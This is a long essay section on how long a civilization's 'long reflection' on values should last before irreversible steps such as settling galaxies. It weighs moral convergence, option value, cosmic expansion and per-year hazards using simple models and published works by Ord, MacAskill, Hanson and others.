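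These calculations assume that the civilization would recognize an answer if it found one. They also count only the failure to find an answer as evidence, although people would usually have other evidence too. If people kept settling parts of a question, they would have a reason to continue, while a proof of impossibility could end one line of search at once.

In population ethics, formal arguments have proven that no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up something else, as Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*. Another thousand years of searching would not produce a theory that keeps everything, but people could use some of that time to work out which principle they would least regret losing.

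AI could help us find out sooner which questions are hopeless. Because T measures work, AI systems that did 1,000 years' worth of thinking in a year might provide most of the evidence in the table within that year. Their failure to answer a question would be weaker evidence that it is hopeless if they all had the same blind spot.

### Would everyone reach the same values?

Whether questions of value have discoverable answers depends partly on whether careful reflection would lead different people to the same conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think it unlikely, whether or not moral realism is true, that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, even under reasonably good conditions.

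They don't find present agreement very reassuring. People with different values all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing a disease. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in uniform bliss who have hardly any preferences, while the second might see little value in such lives.

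People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction. They will still be close together, but if they keep walking for 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart.

On this picture, more time could increase disagreement. If reflection were a pure random walk, the typical distance between two people's views would grow with the square root of the time they spent reflecting, so it would be ten times as large after 10,000 years as after 100. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest only that reflection is partly random, and good arguments might pull people back together.

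Such a pull would be more likely if moral realism were true, because there would be a moral truth for people to find. Even then, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to seem so strange that many people who learned it wouldn't want to act on it.

One argument is that, if anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect people to agree on the "free parameters" of ethics. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. They might also reflect in different ways. For example, one might give up an intuition for the sake of a simpler theory when the other wouldn't.

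Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent parameters, they would have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all of them. With 50 parameters, the chance would be 0.5%.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high standard for agreement. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so two people who agree on nearly everything can each regard the other's ideal future as a huge loss. A civilization that mainly wants to avoid terrible mistakes needs much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill also accept that some moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would recognize once pointed out. Reflection could therefore bring people's views closer together while they corrected these errors, then stop doing so or even push their views further apart.

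They think it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that humans, aliens and AIs would converge widely, than that humans would converge only with each other. Shared human preferences seem too imprecise to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so something about the world itself would have to lead them there. If they are right, a civilization could look for early signs of convergence among very different minds, such as AI systems with different starting values. If it found none, waiting a long time for humans to agree would look much less promising.

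### Values that reflection leaves open

Even one person's reflection might have more than one possible result. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), Lukas Gloor imagines someone reflecting in ideal conditions. She has a superintelligent advisor, talks with simulated historical figures, and experiments on copies of herself who encounter the same ideas in a different order.

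A person with more time to reflect would still have to decide whom to reflect with, whether to enhance her mind, which experiments to run and when to stop. If slightly different decisions would lead her to very different values, her idealized values are "under-defined", in Gloor's term, and even someone who knew everything about her couldn't identify a single set of values as hers. This is close to Carlsmith's conclusion that people have to create their values as well as discover them.

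Gloor compares moral views to mountains hidden by fog. If realism is true, the fog will lift to reveal a single mountain. If anti-realism is true, the lifting fog may reveal several, and it would make no sense to ask which is correct. Some people would see a mountain they already wanted to climb. Others would find every choice arbitrary, and another thousand years of looking might not help them.

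Population ethics is one of the areas where Gloor expects to find several mountains. *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, also from 2022, starts from the premise that things are valuable only because of someone's interests or goals. This premise gives some guidance about how to treat people who already exist but much less about whom to create, because that choice determines how many people there will be and what goals they will have.

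Reflection can still be useful to an anti-realist. Gloor thinks there is always some fog, so people can't be sure how many mountains there are. Their values may also rest on factual mistakes. For example, someone with a simple theory of human motivation might change her view of well-being after learning more neuroscience. Gloor's rule, which doesn't depend on moral realism, is that reflection is worth the time as long as the value of the information exceeds the opportunity cost.

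In the discussion of *Reminder*, a 2025 post arguing that morality is an unsolved problem, Gloor describes morality as "real but under-defined". Several answers are defensible, but others are clearly wrong. One example of a mistake is adopting Ayn Rand's philosophy at 14 after reading a single book. On this view, reflection can rule out many answers even if it can't reduce them to one.

In the same discussion, Dai asked Gloor why anyone should settle now on basic assumptions about how to reason, when people might later be able to find out what they would conclude if they adopted a set of assumptions and thought for a hundred years. Dai also asked why Gloor shouldn't wait 1,000 years himself, if he wouldn't have advised people 1,000 years ago to lock in their assumptions.

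Gloor had already argued that reasoning never ends unless people commit to some assumptions, and that the timing of that commitment will always feel arbitrary. He added that he might not have worked so hard on ethics if he had expected to stay uncertain about most of it.

Dai's question is difficult to answer for a civilization about to do something irreversible, since people in 1025 would have locked in a good deal that almost everyone now rejects. But someone could ask the same question in 3025, and again a thousand years later, so a civilization can't use it to decide when to stop reflecting. Gloor's convictions are also less final than Dai's question suggests, since he means little more by a conviction than high confidence that one won't change one's mind. A civilization could let people form convictions and act on them in ways that others could undo, and ask Dai's question only before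 steps that nobody could undo.

Someone might still argue for waiting in case there is an answer. MacAskill offered a similar argument in his 2018 interview with Wiblin. Suppose a person is 90% sure that nothing is right or wrong. She loses nothing by acting on the other 10%, because if nothing is wrong, giving money to an effective charity can't be a mistake. MacAskill believes the argument works but concedes that it is much harder to make formally than it sounds. By the same reasoning, a civilization would lose nothing by waiting while it looks for moral truth, since nothing would be at stake if there were none.

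Gloor accepts a version of this for people who have no moral convictions yet, but not for those who do. Someone committed to reducing suffering gives up something she cares about if she puts that goal aside to keep searching, even if hers is only one of several defensible views. This seems right, and it applies to almost any real civilization, since most of its members would lose something they care about by waiting.

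### What people can do without an answer

MacAskill told Wiblin that people might conclude from the long reflection that they can't resolve some fundamental disagreements and should compromise. Part of civilization could pursue art and flourishing, while large parts of the rest pursued pure bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group could then have a future it considers close to the best possible.

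Finding an option that both sides like can be worth more than finding out which side is right. Suppose the civilization choosing between an empty galaxy and a trillion people discovers that it could instead support 100 billion people, each with a welfare of 9.

| Option | Value if totalism is right (trillions) | Value if the critical-level view is right (trillions) | Expected value at 60% confidence in totalism (trillions) |
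|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the galaxy empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A trillion people with a welfare of 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion people with a welfare of 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.82 |

Discovering the new option raises the expected value from 0.2 trillion to 0.82 trillion, whereas learning which theory is correct with only the old options would have raised it to 0.6 trillion. The discovery also reduces the value of learning which theory is correct from 0.4 trillion to 0.06 trillion. These figures assume that a unit of welfare matters equally on both theories, which philosophers dispute. But the new option looks good even without that assumption, because it is the best of the three on the critical-level view and within 10% of the best on totalism.

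A civilization can agree to share the galaxies before it knows whether the question has an answer. But agreement should be easier once people learn they won't get an answer, because they have less reason to share while they still expect to win everything by argument.

Not every dispute has a good compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship. They may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, since resources used only to worship one god can't also be used only to worship the other. The same problem arises between people who each want as many resources as possible for a different, very specific moral purpose. Bargaining also creates an incentive to make threats. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get resources from someone who does.

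Waiting could make a compromise harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if people bargained today, many of them might get most of what they want, because their main desires take few resources to satisfy. Once they are extremely rich, they may mostly want things they can never have enough of, such as more galaxies. A civilization that expects to compromise might therefore do better to agree on shares early, though it would then divide the galaxies before it knew which views had the better arguments.

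## When does another century cost more than it adds?

Prolonging reflection has two downsides for a civilization. As the universe expands, some galaxies it could have settled move out of reach. Each year of waiting also carries some chance of ruining the opportunity through catastrophe, lock-in or corruption of the reflection itself. The loss of galaxies is tiny and fairly well understood. Nobody knows the size of the annual hazard, but it could easily be a million times larger.

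### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region this light can reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

The radius of the reachable universe, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year each year. Its volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, the same figure he gives in *The Precipice*. On average, about three galaxies pass out of reach each year.

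| Wait before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

The first two rows scale down Ord's yearly figure, and the rest are his. Waiting 10,000 years would mean losing about 30,000 of some 20 billion galaxies. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilization achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. By that standard, 10,000 years of reflection would be worthwhile if it made the future 0.0002% better.

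Even a very late century of reflection is worth the delay if nobody knows how hard the question is. On the illustrative curve for unknown difficulty, the hundredth century adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an answer. That is more than 50,000 times the loss from a century of cosmic expansion.

Stars also burn while a civilization waits, but Ord doesn't think this has to matter much. Stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilization that learned to use energy sources like that would lose little by letting the stars burn.

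These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it grew denser, the universe could eventually tear itself apart, and if the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a civilization could reach. Learning that either will happen would matter a great deal to plans spanning billions of years, but probably very little to a choice between one millennium and ten.

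### Counting lives instead of shares

The loss from delay looks much larger when we count people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars, and supposes that each could support 10 billion people. We would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ if the people were digital.

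Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a slight change in the chance of ever settling them outweighs any delay people could realistically cause. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

At that exchange rate, a 10,000-year delay is about as bad as an extra thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. This supports the case for a long reflection, which would have to prevent only a very small risk to justify the delay. But the case weakens if waiting adds risk, since an extra risk of just one in a billion a year would do as much harm over that period as the delay itself.

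The argument also depends on giving full weight to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom considers a view on which we have obligations mainly to people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that people now alive will die of old age during the wait.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to advanced AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Ord's long reflection would allow ordinary medicine to continue but would postpone steps such as building superintelligence. Anyone who thinks only superintelligence could cure ageing in time to save them would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the wait, or to break the rules if they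 could.

### What could go wrong during the wait?

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that the wait itself would be dangerous. Within a few decades, many small choices that push in the same direction can add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, nobody decided that the world should build its cities around cars, but rebuilding those cities without them would now take generations. Hanson thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would amount to having a world government, with far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would take.

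Hanson also fears that the wait might never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

One reply is that people need to prevent only changes that are irreversible in principle. They could go on rebuilding cities and changing their laws, even if those changes would be very hard to reverse. Hanson answers that this distinction is hard to make, because with enough money and coordination people might be able to reverse anything short of extinction.

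Physics makes a few acts clearly irreversible. Ord calculates that travellers who went more than about 8.2 billion light years from Earth could never return or even send a signal home. People on Earth also couldn't influence a settlement in a galaxy that had left the affectable universe, however much they spent. But these cases lie billions of years in the future. Gravity holds the Milky Way together, so a settlement around one of its stars would stay within reach. Whether anyone could reverse it would depend on the cost, as Hanson says. A workable ban would have to cover some acts that are merely very expensive to undo, and people would disagree about which ones.

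Still, a ban on a short list of acts, such as launching self-copying probes, would be much less intrusive than an attempt to freeze society. But a single launch could defeat it. If the chance of a successful breach were 0.1% a year, the ban would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a millennium and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

People might break the ban because they wanted to, or because they feared that rivals would break it first. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

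Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each society ignore its rivals. If each had a 60% chance of being absent given that the others were absent, the chance that all three were absent would be about 22%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, but finds it hard to see how anyone could restrain competition without at least one of them.

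So a world government may not be necessary. But a defensive advantage would help a long reflection less than it would help societies that just want to be left alone, because it would protect a country preparing to launch as much as one that wanted to wait.

Individual leaders may also accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent when deploying advanced AI, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. For the same reason, an ageing ruler would be tempted to end a thousand-year wait in its third decade.

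Assadi suggests that AI systems with stable goals might enforce laws and keep a civilization's values from changing for as long as the systems lasted. That would make a breach less likely but also increase the danger of lock-in if people chose the goals badly.

Of these dangers, only those that recur each year make a longer wait worse than a shorter one. If setting up a world government carried a one-off 10% risk of permanent tyranny, a civilization would run that risk whether it planned to reflect for a century or for ten thousand years, so it would be a reason not to start but wouldn't justify stopping early. Hanson's worry seems to involve both kinds of danger, because creating the regime would be risky and each new generation raised under it might find it harder to imagine leaving.

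### Could people keep reflecting well?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep up a 10,000-year reflection without harming themselves or the environment. About 400 generations would have to accept limits that their distant ancestors had chosen. Stocker also suggests that people may need to do moral philosophy while dealing with real situations rather than apart from them, and questions whether there is a single best future to discover. Both of these points concern the benefits of waiting, and could be right even if waiting were perfectly safe.

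A sheltered society might also become worse at finding the truth if its economy stagnated. Without growth, people could gain only at each other's expense, and they might start using moral arguments to win fights over resources. Ideas could spread because they were fun to believe or because believers punished doubters, and fewer practical failures would expose the false ones. Critics who find this persuasive would rather people reflect while the economy grows and settlers spread through space.

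This objection is stronger against very long waits. Ord's version of the long reflection allows ordinary growth, but a civilization confined to one solar system would eventually run out of room to grow. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If power use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,600 years. People could therefore reflect for several centuries while growth continued, but energy use could not grow much during most of a 10,000-year reflection. The economy might keep growing in other ways, though probably not anywhere near today's rate for another 8,000 years.

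### The best length

We can combine the costs and benefits in a simple model. Let P(T) be the chance that the civilization has the right answer after T years, and let h be the annual hazard. If the future is worth 1 when the civilization acts on the right answer and nothing otherwise, the expected value of waiting T years is:

V(T) = P(T) × exp(−hT)

The second factor is the chance that the opportunity survives the wait. Another year is worthwhile if it raises P by a larger proportion than the hazard reduces the chance of survival. Suppose the civilization has a 50% chance of having the answer and the hazard is 0.1% a year. Another century would have to raise the chance of having the answer by a little over 5 percentage points to be worth the risk. On the unknown-difficulty curve, which reaches 50% after a millennium, the next century adds only 1 point, so the civilization should have stopped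 much earlier.

For that curve, the best wait T solves T × ln(T/10) = 1/h. For the constant-chance curve with an average of 200 years, it is T = 200 × ln(1 + 1/(200h)). The table also includes the curve for three 300-year steps that must come in order.

| Annual hazard | Risk per century | Best wait, unknown difficulty | Best wait, constant chance | Best wait, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 57 years | 81 years | 240 years |
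| 0.1% | 9.5% | 300 years | 360 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,900 years | 790 years | 2,000 years |
| Cosmic expansion only | 0.000002% | 100,000 years | 3,400 years | 6,600 years |

The hazard largely determines whether the best wait is decades, centuries or millennia. Whether the hazard is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the best waits on the three curves differ from each other by a factor of about four at most. If cosmic expansion is the only drawback of waiting, they differ by a factor of almost 30. People who disagree about whether to reflect for 100 years or 2,000 may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to wait, even if they talk mostly about how hard ethics is.

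The exact length of the wait has little effect on the chance of success. If the difficulty is unknown and the hazard is 0.1%, the best wait gives a 27% chance of surviving and having the answer. Waiting half as long would give 25%, and twice as long 24%. Cutting the hazard to 0.01% and adjusting the wait would raise the chance to 47%. A civilization would gain far more by making the wait safer than by calculating its ideal length, which supports Ord's view that security should come before reflection.

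### What would justify 10,000 years?

Waiting 10,000 years is best on the unknown-difficulty curve only if the hazard is about 0.14% per century. Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century, one in six, is more than a hundred times higher. If the hazard stayed at that level, the best wait would be about 190 years on the unknown-difficulty curve and 260 years on the constant-chance curve.

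On the constant-chance curve, no realistic hazard is low enough to justify 10,000 years of reflection. The civilization would almost certainly have the answer long before then, and the slow loss of galaxies alone would be reason to stop after about 3,400 years.

These figures assume a constant risk, but Ord expects a secure civilization to keep reducing it. If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, as in his example, the best wait on the unknown-difficulty curve is the full 100,000 years, because each extra century adds more than the risk takes away. On the constant-chance curve, the best wait is still about 1,000 years.

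Ord's preference for thousands of years is therefore reasonable if he is right that the danger would keep falling and the questions might be extremely hard. But his example covers only existential catastrophe, and other parts of the hazard might not fall. If Hanson is right, the chance that people never leave the reflection could rise as they get used to it. The civilization could also lose good answers to dogma, and with the earlier illustrative numbers, that alone would limit the best wait to about 510 years.

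### What if acting without an answer is worth something?

The model's most important assumption is that acting without the right answer is worth nothing. This might be roughly true if only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think. But a civilization that had settled the easy questions, avoided the worst mistakes and agreed on a compromise might do well without resolving its deepest disputes.

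Let v be the value of acting without the answer, compared with 1 for acting on it. The expected value of waiting becomes:

V(T) = (v + (1 − v) × P(T)) × exp(−hT)

Waiting now puts something valuable at risk, so the best wait is shorter.

| Value of acting without an answer | Hazard 0.1%, unknown difficulty | Hazard 0.1%, constant chance | Hazard 0.01%, unknown difficulty | Hazard 0.01%, constant chance |
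|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 years | 360 years | 1,900 years | 790 years |
| 0.5 | 88 years | 220 years | 740 years | 650 years |
| 0.9 | Don't wait | Don't wait | 120 years | 330 years |

The compromise of creating 100 billion people with a welfare of 9 had an expected value of 0.82 trillion, compared with 0.88 trillion for a civilization that first learned which theory was correct. That makes v about 0.93, so the best waits would be even shorter than those in the last row. A good compromise can therefore shorten the best wait by many centuries.

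If acting without an answer would be worse than doing nothing, the civilization could leave the galaxies alone. That choice has a value of zero in the model, so the first row still applies.

The model also treats the hazard as ending when the civilization acts. Settling many star systems would remove some dangers, and Ord compares a civilization spread across many worlds to a species, which is harder to destroy than a single organism. But settlement wouldn't necessarily protect people from hostile AI or a slow corruption of their values. If nearly all the value lies in the distant future, a danger that settlement wouldn't reduce gives people little reason to hurry.

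In the model, impatience has the same effect as danger. Someone who thinks each year of delay makes the future 0.1% less valuable should choose the waits in the 0.1% row, even if waiting is perfectly safe. Bostrom doesn't discount the future this way in his main argument, though he says the argument could still hold with some discounting.

Nobody knows the hazard, but a civilization can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a year, as a strong critic might say, or 0.01%, as an optimist might. If acting without an answer is worth nothing and the difficulty is unknown, the best wait is still about 1,900 years. Even the best wait for a 1% hazard would give only an 11% chance of success, so the civilization does best to plan for a hazard of 0.01%, where it has more to gain.

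That conclusion reverses if acting without an answer is worth half as much as acting on the right one. The civilization would then have a lot to lose if the critic were right, and it would do best not to wait on either the unknown-difficulty or the constant-chance curve. If it had to fix the length of the wait in advance, its choice between two thousand years and none could depend on how good a future it could build without the answer.

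## Must the length be fixed in advance?

A civilization can reflect for a century, review what it has learned, and then decide whether to continue, instead of committing at the start to two thousand years or none. Ord's version of the long reflection allows this, because people need to be confident enough about each irreversible step only when they take it, and they can take different steps at different times.

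### What is it worth to keep the choice open?

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could either preserve or develop. People who preserve it can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn more about the benefits of each option, they have a stronger reason to delay developing it. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

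Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. If D is the later benefit of developing the land and N the later benefit of not developing it, then:

option value = E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N])

E means expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the benefits before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they pick whichever option looks better today. The difference is never negative, even for people who don't mind risk.

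Suppose a civilization thinks two theories of value are equally likely. Settling space according to the right theory is worth 100, and settling it according to the wrong one is worth 0. The zero is plausible. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of a civilization that maximizes satisfied desires when only pleasure and pain matter, and so loses nearly all the possible value. Suppose also that each century of waiting loses 1% of whatever the future is worth.

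Acting now is worth 50, and acting once the question is settled is worth 100. If the next century has a 30% chance of settling it, waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, so the option value is 15. The delay reduces this expected value by 1%, to about 64. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of an answer falls below about 1%.

That threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If settling space by the wrong theory were worth 60 instead of 0, acting now would be worth 80, and waiting the century would be worthwhile only if it had at least about a 4% chance of producing an answer.

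The civilization can repeat this decision every century. The table compares doing so with fixing the best length in advance, using the earlier illustrative returns curves.

| Returns curve | Best fixed length | Value | When to give up if deciding each century | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | 650 years | 92 | Never | 97 |
| Unknown difficulty | 740 years | 68 | After 2,700 years without an answer | 73 |
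| Three steps | 1,700 years | 81 | Never | 91 |

Deciding in stages is better on all three curves because the civilization can act soon after it finds an answer. With a fixed length of 740 years, it would keep waiting even if it found the answer in year 200. Deciding in stages also makes it sensible to persist for longer when the difficulty is unknown, since the civilization waits another century only if it still lacks an answer.

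These gains depend on the civilization recognizing the answer when it finds it. If it can't, it would have to rely on something closer to a fixed length.

### Which steps can come early?

*Reversibility*, an essay about acting when long-term effects are hard to predict, recommends actions that are easier to reverse. It defines reversing an action as undoing all its consequences. Taken strictly, this definition would make almost no action reversible, so it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to undo a step.

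Suppose the civilization in the example acts now on its best guess. If it learns during the next century that the guess was wrong, it can switch to the right theory at a cost of r points out of 100. If q is the chance of learning the answer that century, acting now is better than waiting when:

r < (1 + q)/q

With a 30% chance of an answer, the civilization should act now if it would lose less than about 4 points by switching. With a 1% chance, it should act even if it would lose all 100, which is the same threshold as before.

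So a civilization could try a new voting system or a twenty-adult household almost immediately, provided people were free to leave, and leave settling other galaxies until last. Hanson thinks preventing practically irreversible change for centuries is a terrible idea, but he allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions. Staged reflection could come fairly close to that.

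However, distance is a poor guide to the order. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company that seized resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. A rush to build solar collectors near the Sun might therefore be harder to undo than a scientific mission to another star. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science.

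We can leave other galaxies alone the longest because so little is lost by doing so. If cosmic expansion were the only source of loss, waiting another century would be worthwhile in the example even with a one in 50 million chance of finding an answer. The real threshold would be higher, since someone might break the ban during that century.

People could also launch probes first and decide later what the probes should do. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Probes travelling there at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 25,000 years after a light signal sent at the same moment, so people could reflect for up to 25,000 years after the launch and still get instructions there first. But they would have to trust the probes to obey those instructions after more than two million years, and I wouldn't want to rely on that.

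The economic argument for waiting also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption seems right for mathematics and most of philosophy, but people might learn what life in a distant settlement does to them only by living in one.

A small settlement could then be worth some risk as an experiment. The original argument compared full development with none, but Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions change when people can develop gradually. A few outposts that people could later abandon would provide some of the experience of a full settlement at much less risk.

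People would still have to interpret such experiments carefully. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes two societies, one that raises many children and a slightly happier one that raises none. Migration from the first to the second would make the childless society look better, though it couldn't survive without the other.

### Starting with a month

In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, from Forethought, MacAskill proposes starting the reflection in stages. The country leading in AI would pause frontier development for a month, after which its leaders could extend the pause by another month, then by several more. A global convention could similarly adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

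A month is far easier to get than a century, and people would make each later decision with more information and better AI advice. MacAskill also hopes that, after a little reflection, the most important decision-makers will realize they need much more.

The main weakness is that after the first few extensions, the leading country would need its rivals' agreement to keep pausing. MacAskill points out that this country could pause alone without losing its lead. But each extension would shorten that lead. A country two months ahead could pause for one month by itself, but not for much longer.

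Laws that expire unless people renew them are a more familiar form of staging. MacAskill quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He also gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later.

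MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computing instead of a number of years. That would suit a civilization whose AI systems might do centuries' worth of thinking between two elections.

Some agreements don't work if they are temporary or made late, though. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, two countries might agree to share the galaxies while neither knows which will be first to build self-copying probes. Once one was clearly ahead, it would have less reason to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) concludes that people need to make such deals before they have time for serious reflection.

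An expiry date would defeat the purpose of this kind of deal, because the country that pulled ahead would decline to renew it. A civilization might therefore do best to make a lasting agreement about who gets a share, while leaving open what anyone does with it. That would still lock in who gets a share, and people might later decide they had left someone out, such as digital minds.

### Who could end it, or keep it going?

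Staging gives a lot of power to whoever decides on the next stage. MacAskill describes a danger he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its position for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. Ten terms, each twice as long as the last, would keep it in power for more than 10,000 years. A council that extended a reflection could prolong its power in the same way, and at each extension it could sincerely say that people needed more time.

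The people running the reflection would have reasons to prolong it, including their jobs and status. Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why anyone who could keep up a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Others would gain from ending it early, such as a country whose probes were ready to launch. Neither group should judge whether progress has stalled. A civilization could choose judges by lot and have them hear both sides, though a persuasive AI advisor could still influence them.

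The length of the wait also depends on the voting rule. If ending the wait takes a two-thirds majority, just over a third of voters can prolong it forever, and if continuing takes two-thirds, the same minority can end it. In the example, waiting through a century that achieves nothing loses half a point, while skipping a century with a 30% chance of an answer loses 14. This is a reason to make ending the wait harder than continuing it at first. To reduce the danger of an endless wait, the majority needed to end it could fall over time, perhaps from 80% in the first century to 50% by the tenth.

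In *The Precipice*, Ord makes a related suggestion about options that would close off many others, such as deliberate human extinction. People could delay their ability to choose these options, or require a large supermajority to do so, instead of forbidding them forever.

Every renewal is also a chance for the reflection to end for a bad reason. If the reflection expired every 19 years, as Jefferson would have wanted, it would need 52 renewals to last 1,000 years. With a 1% chance of a wrongful ending each time, it would have a 59% chance of lasting that long. A reflection that began with a month and doubled its total length at each extension would need only 14 extensions, so at the same risk per extension it would have an 87% chance. But the last extension would run for about 680 years, so people would lose most of the benefit of being able to stop.

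Torges treats the length as a choice in his essay for Forethought. In a staged reflection, many generations would share that choice, and none could guarantee that the next would continue.

### Mistaking a slow start for failure

The most natural stopping rule is to continue only if the next century of reflection is worth the delay. This rule can fail badly when reaching an answer takes several steps. With three steps of 300 years each, the chance of an answer in the first century is only 0.5%, below the 1% threshold. A civilization that looked only one century ahead would act immediately and get 50, although continuing to reflect would be worth 91. Looking two centuries ahead would be just enough to avoid this mistake, because the chance of an answer by then is 3%.

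A one-month convention would face an extreme version of this problem. Without faster thinking from AI, its chance of completing all three steps would be about one in 280 billion. Its members should ask whether they have found questions worth more time, since they would learn almost nothing from a lack of answers.

Judges could count completed steps instead of final answers, but they would still have to wait a long time. After two centuries, there is a 51% chance that the civilization hasn't completed even the first step, so a rule that ended the reflection at that point would stop it too soon about half the time. Allowing 900 years for the first step would cut that risk to 5%.

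Judges could also check whether people are still changing their minds, but opinions can change for centuries without improving and can be stable just before a breakthrough.

Waiting up to 900 years for the first step would raise the expected value from 50 to about 89 if the question was slow. If it was hopeless, waiting the full 900 years would reduce the value of acting from 50 to about 46. The two kinds of question would look the same during that time. With these numbers, the wait is worthwhile if the question has at least a one in ten chance of being slow rather than hopeless.
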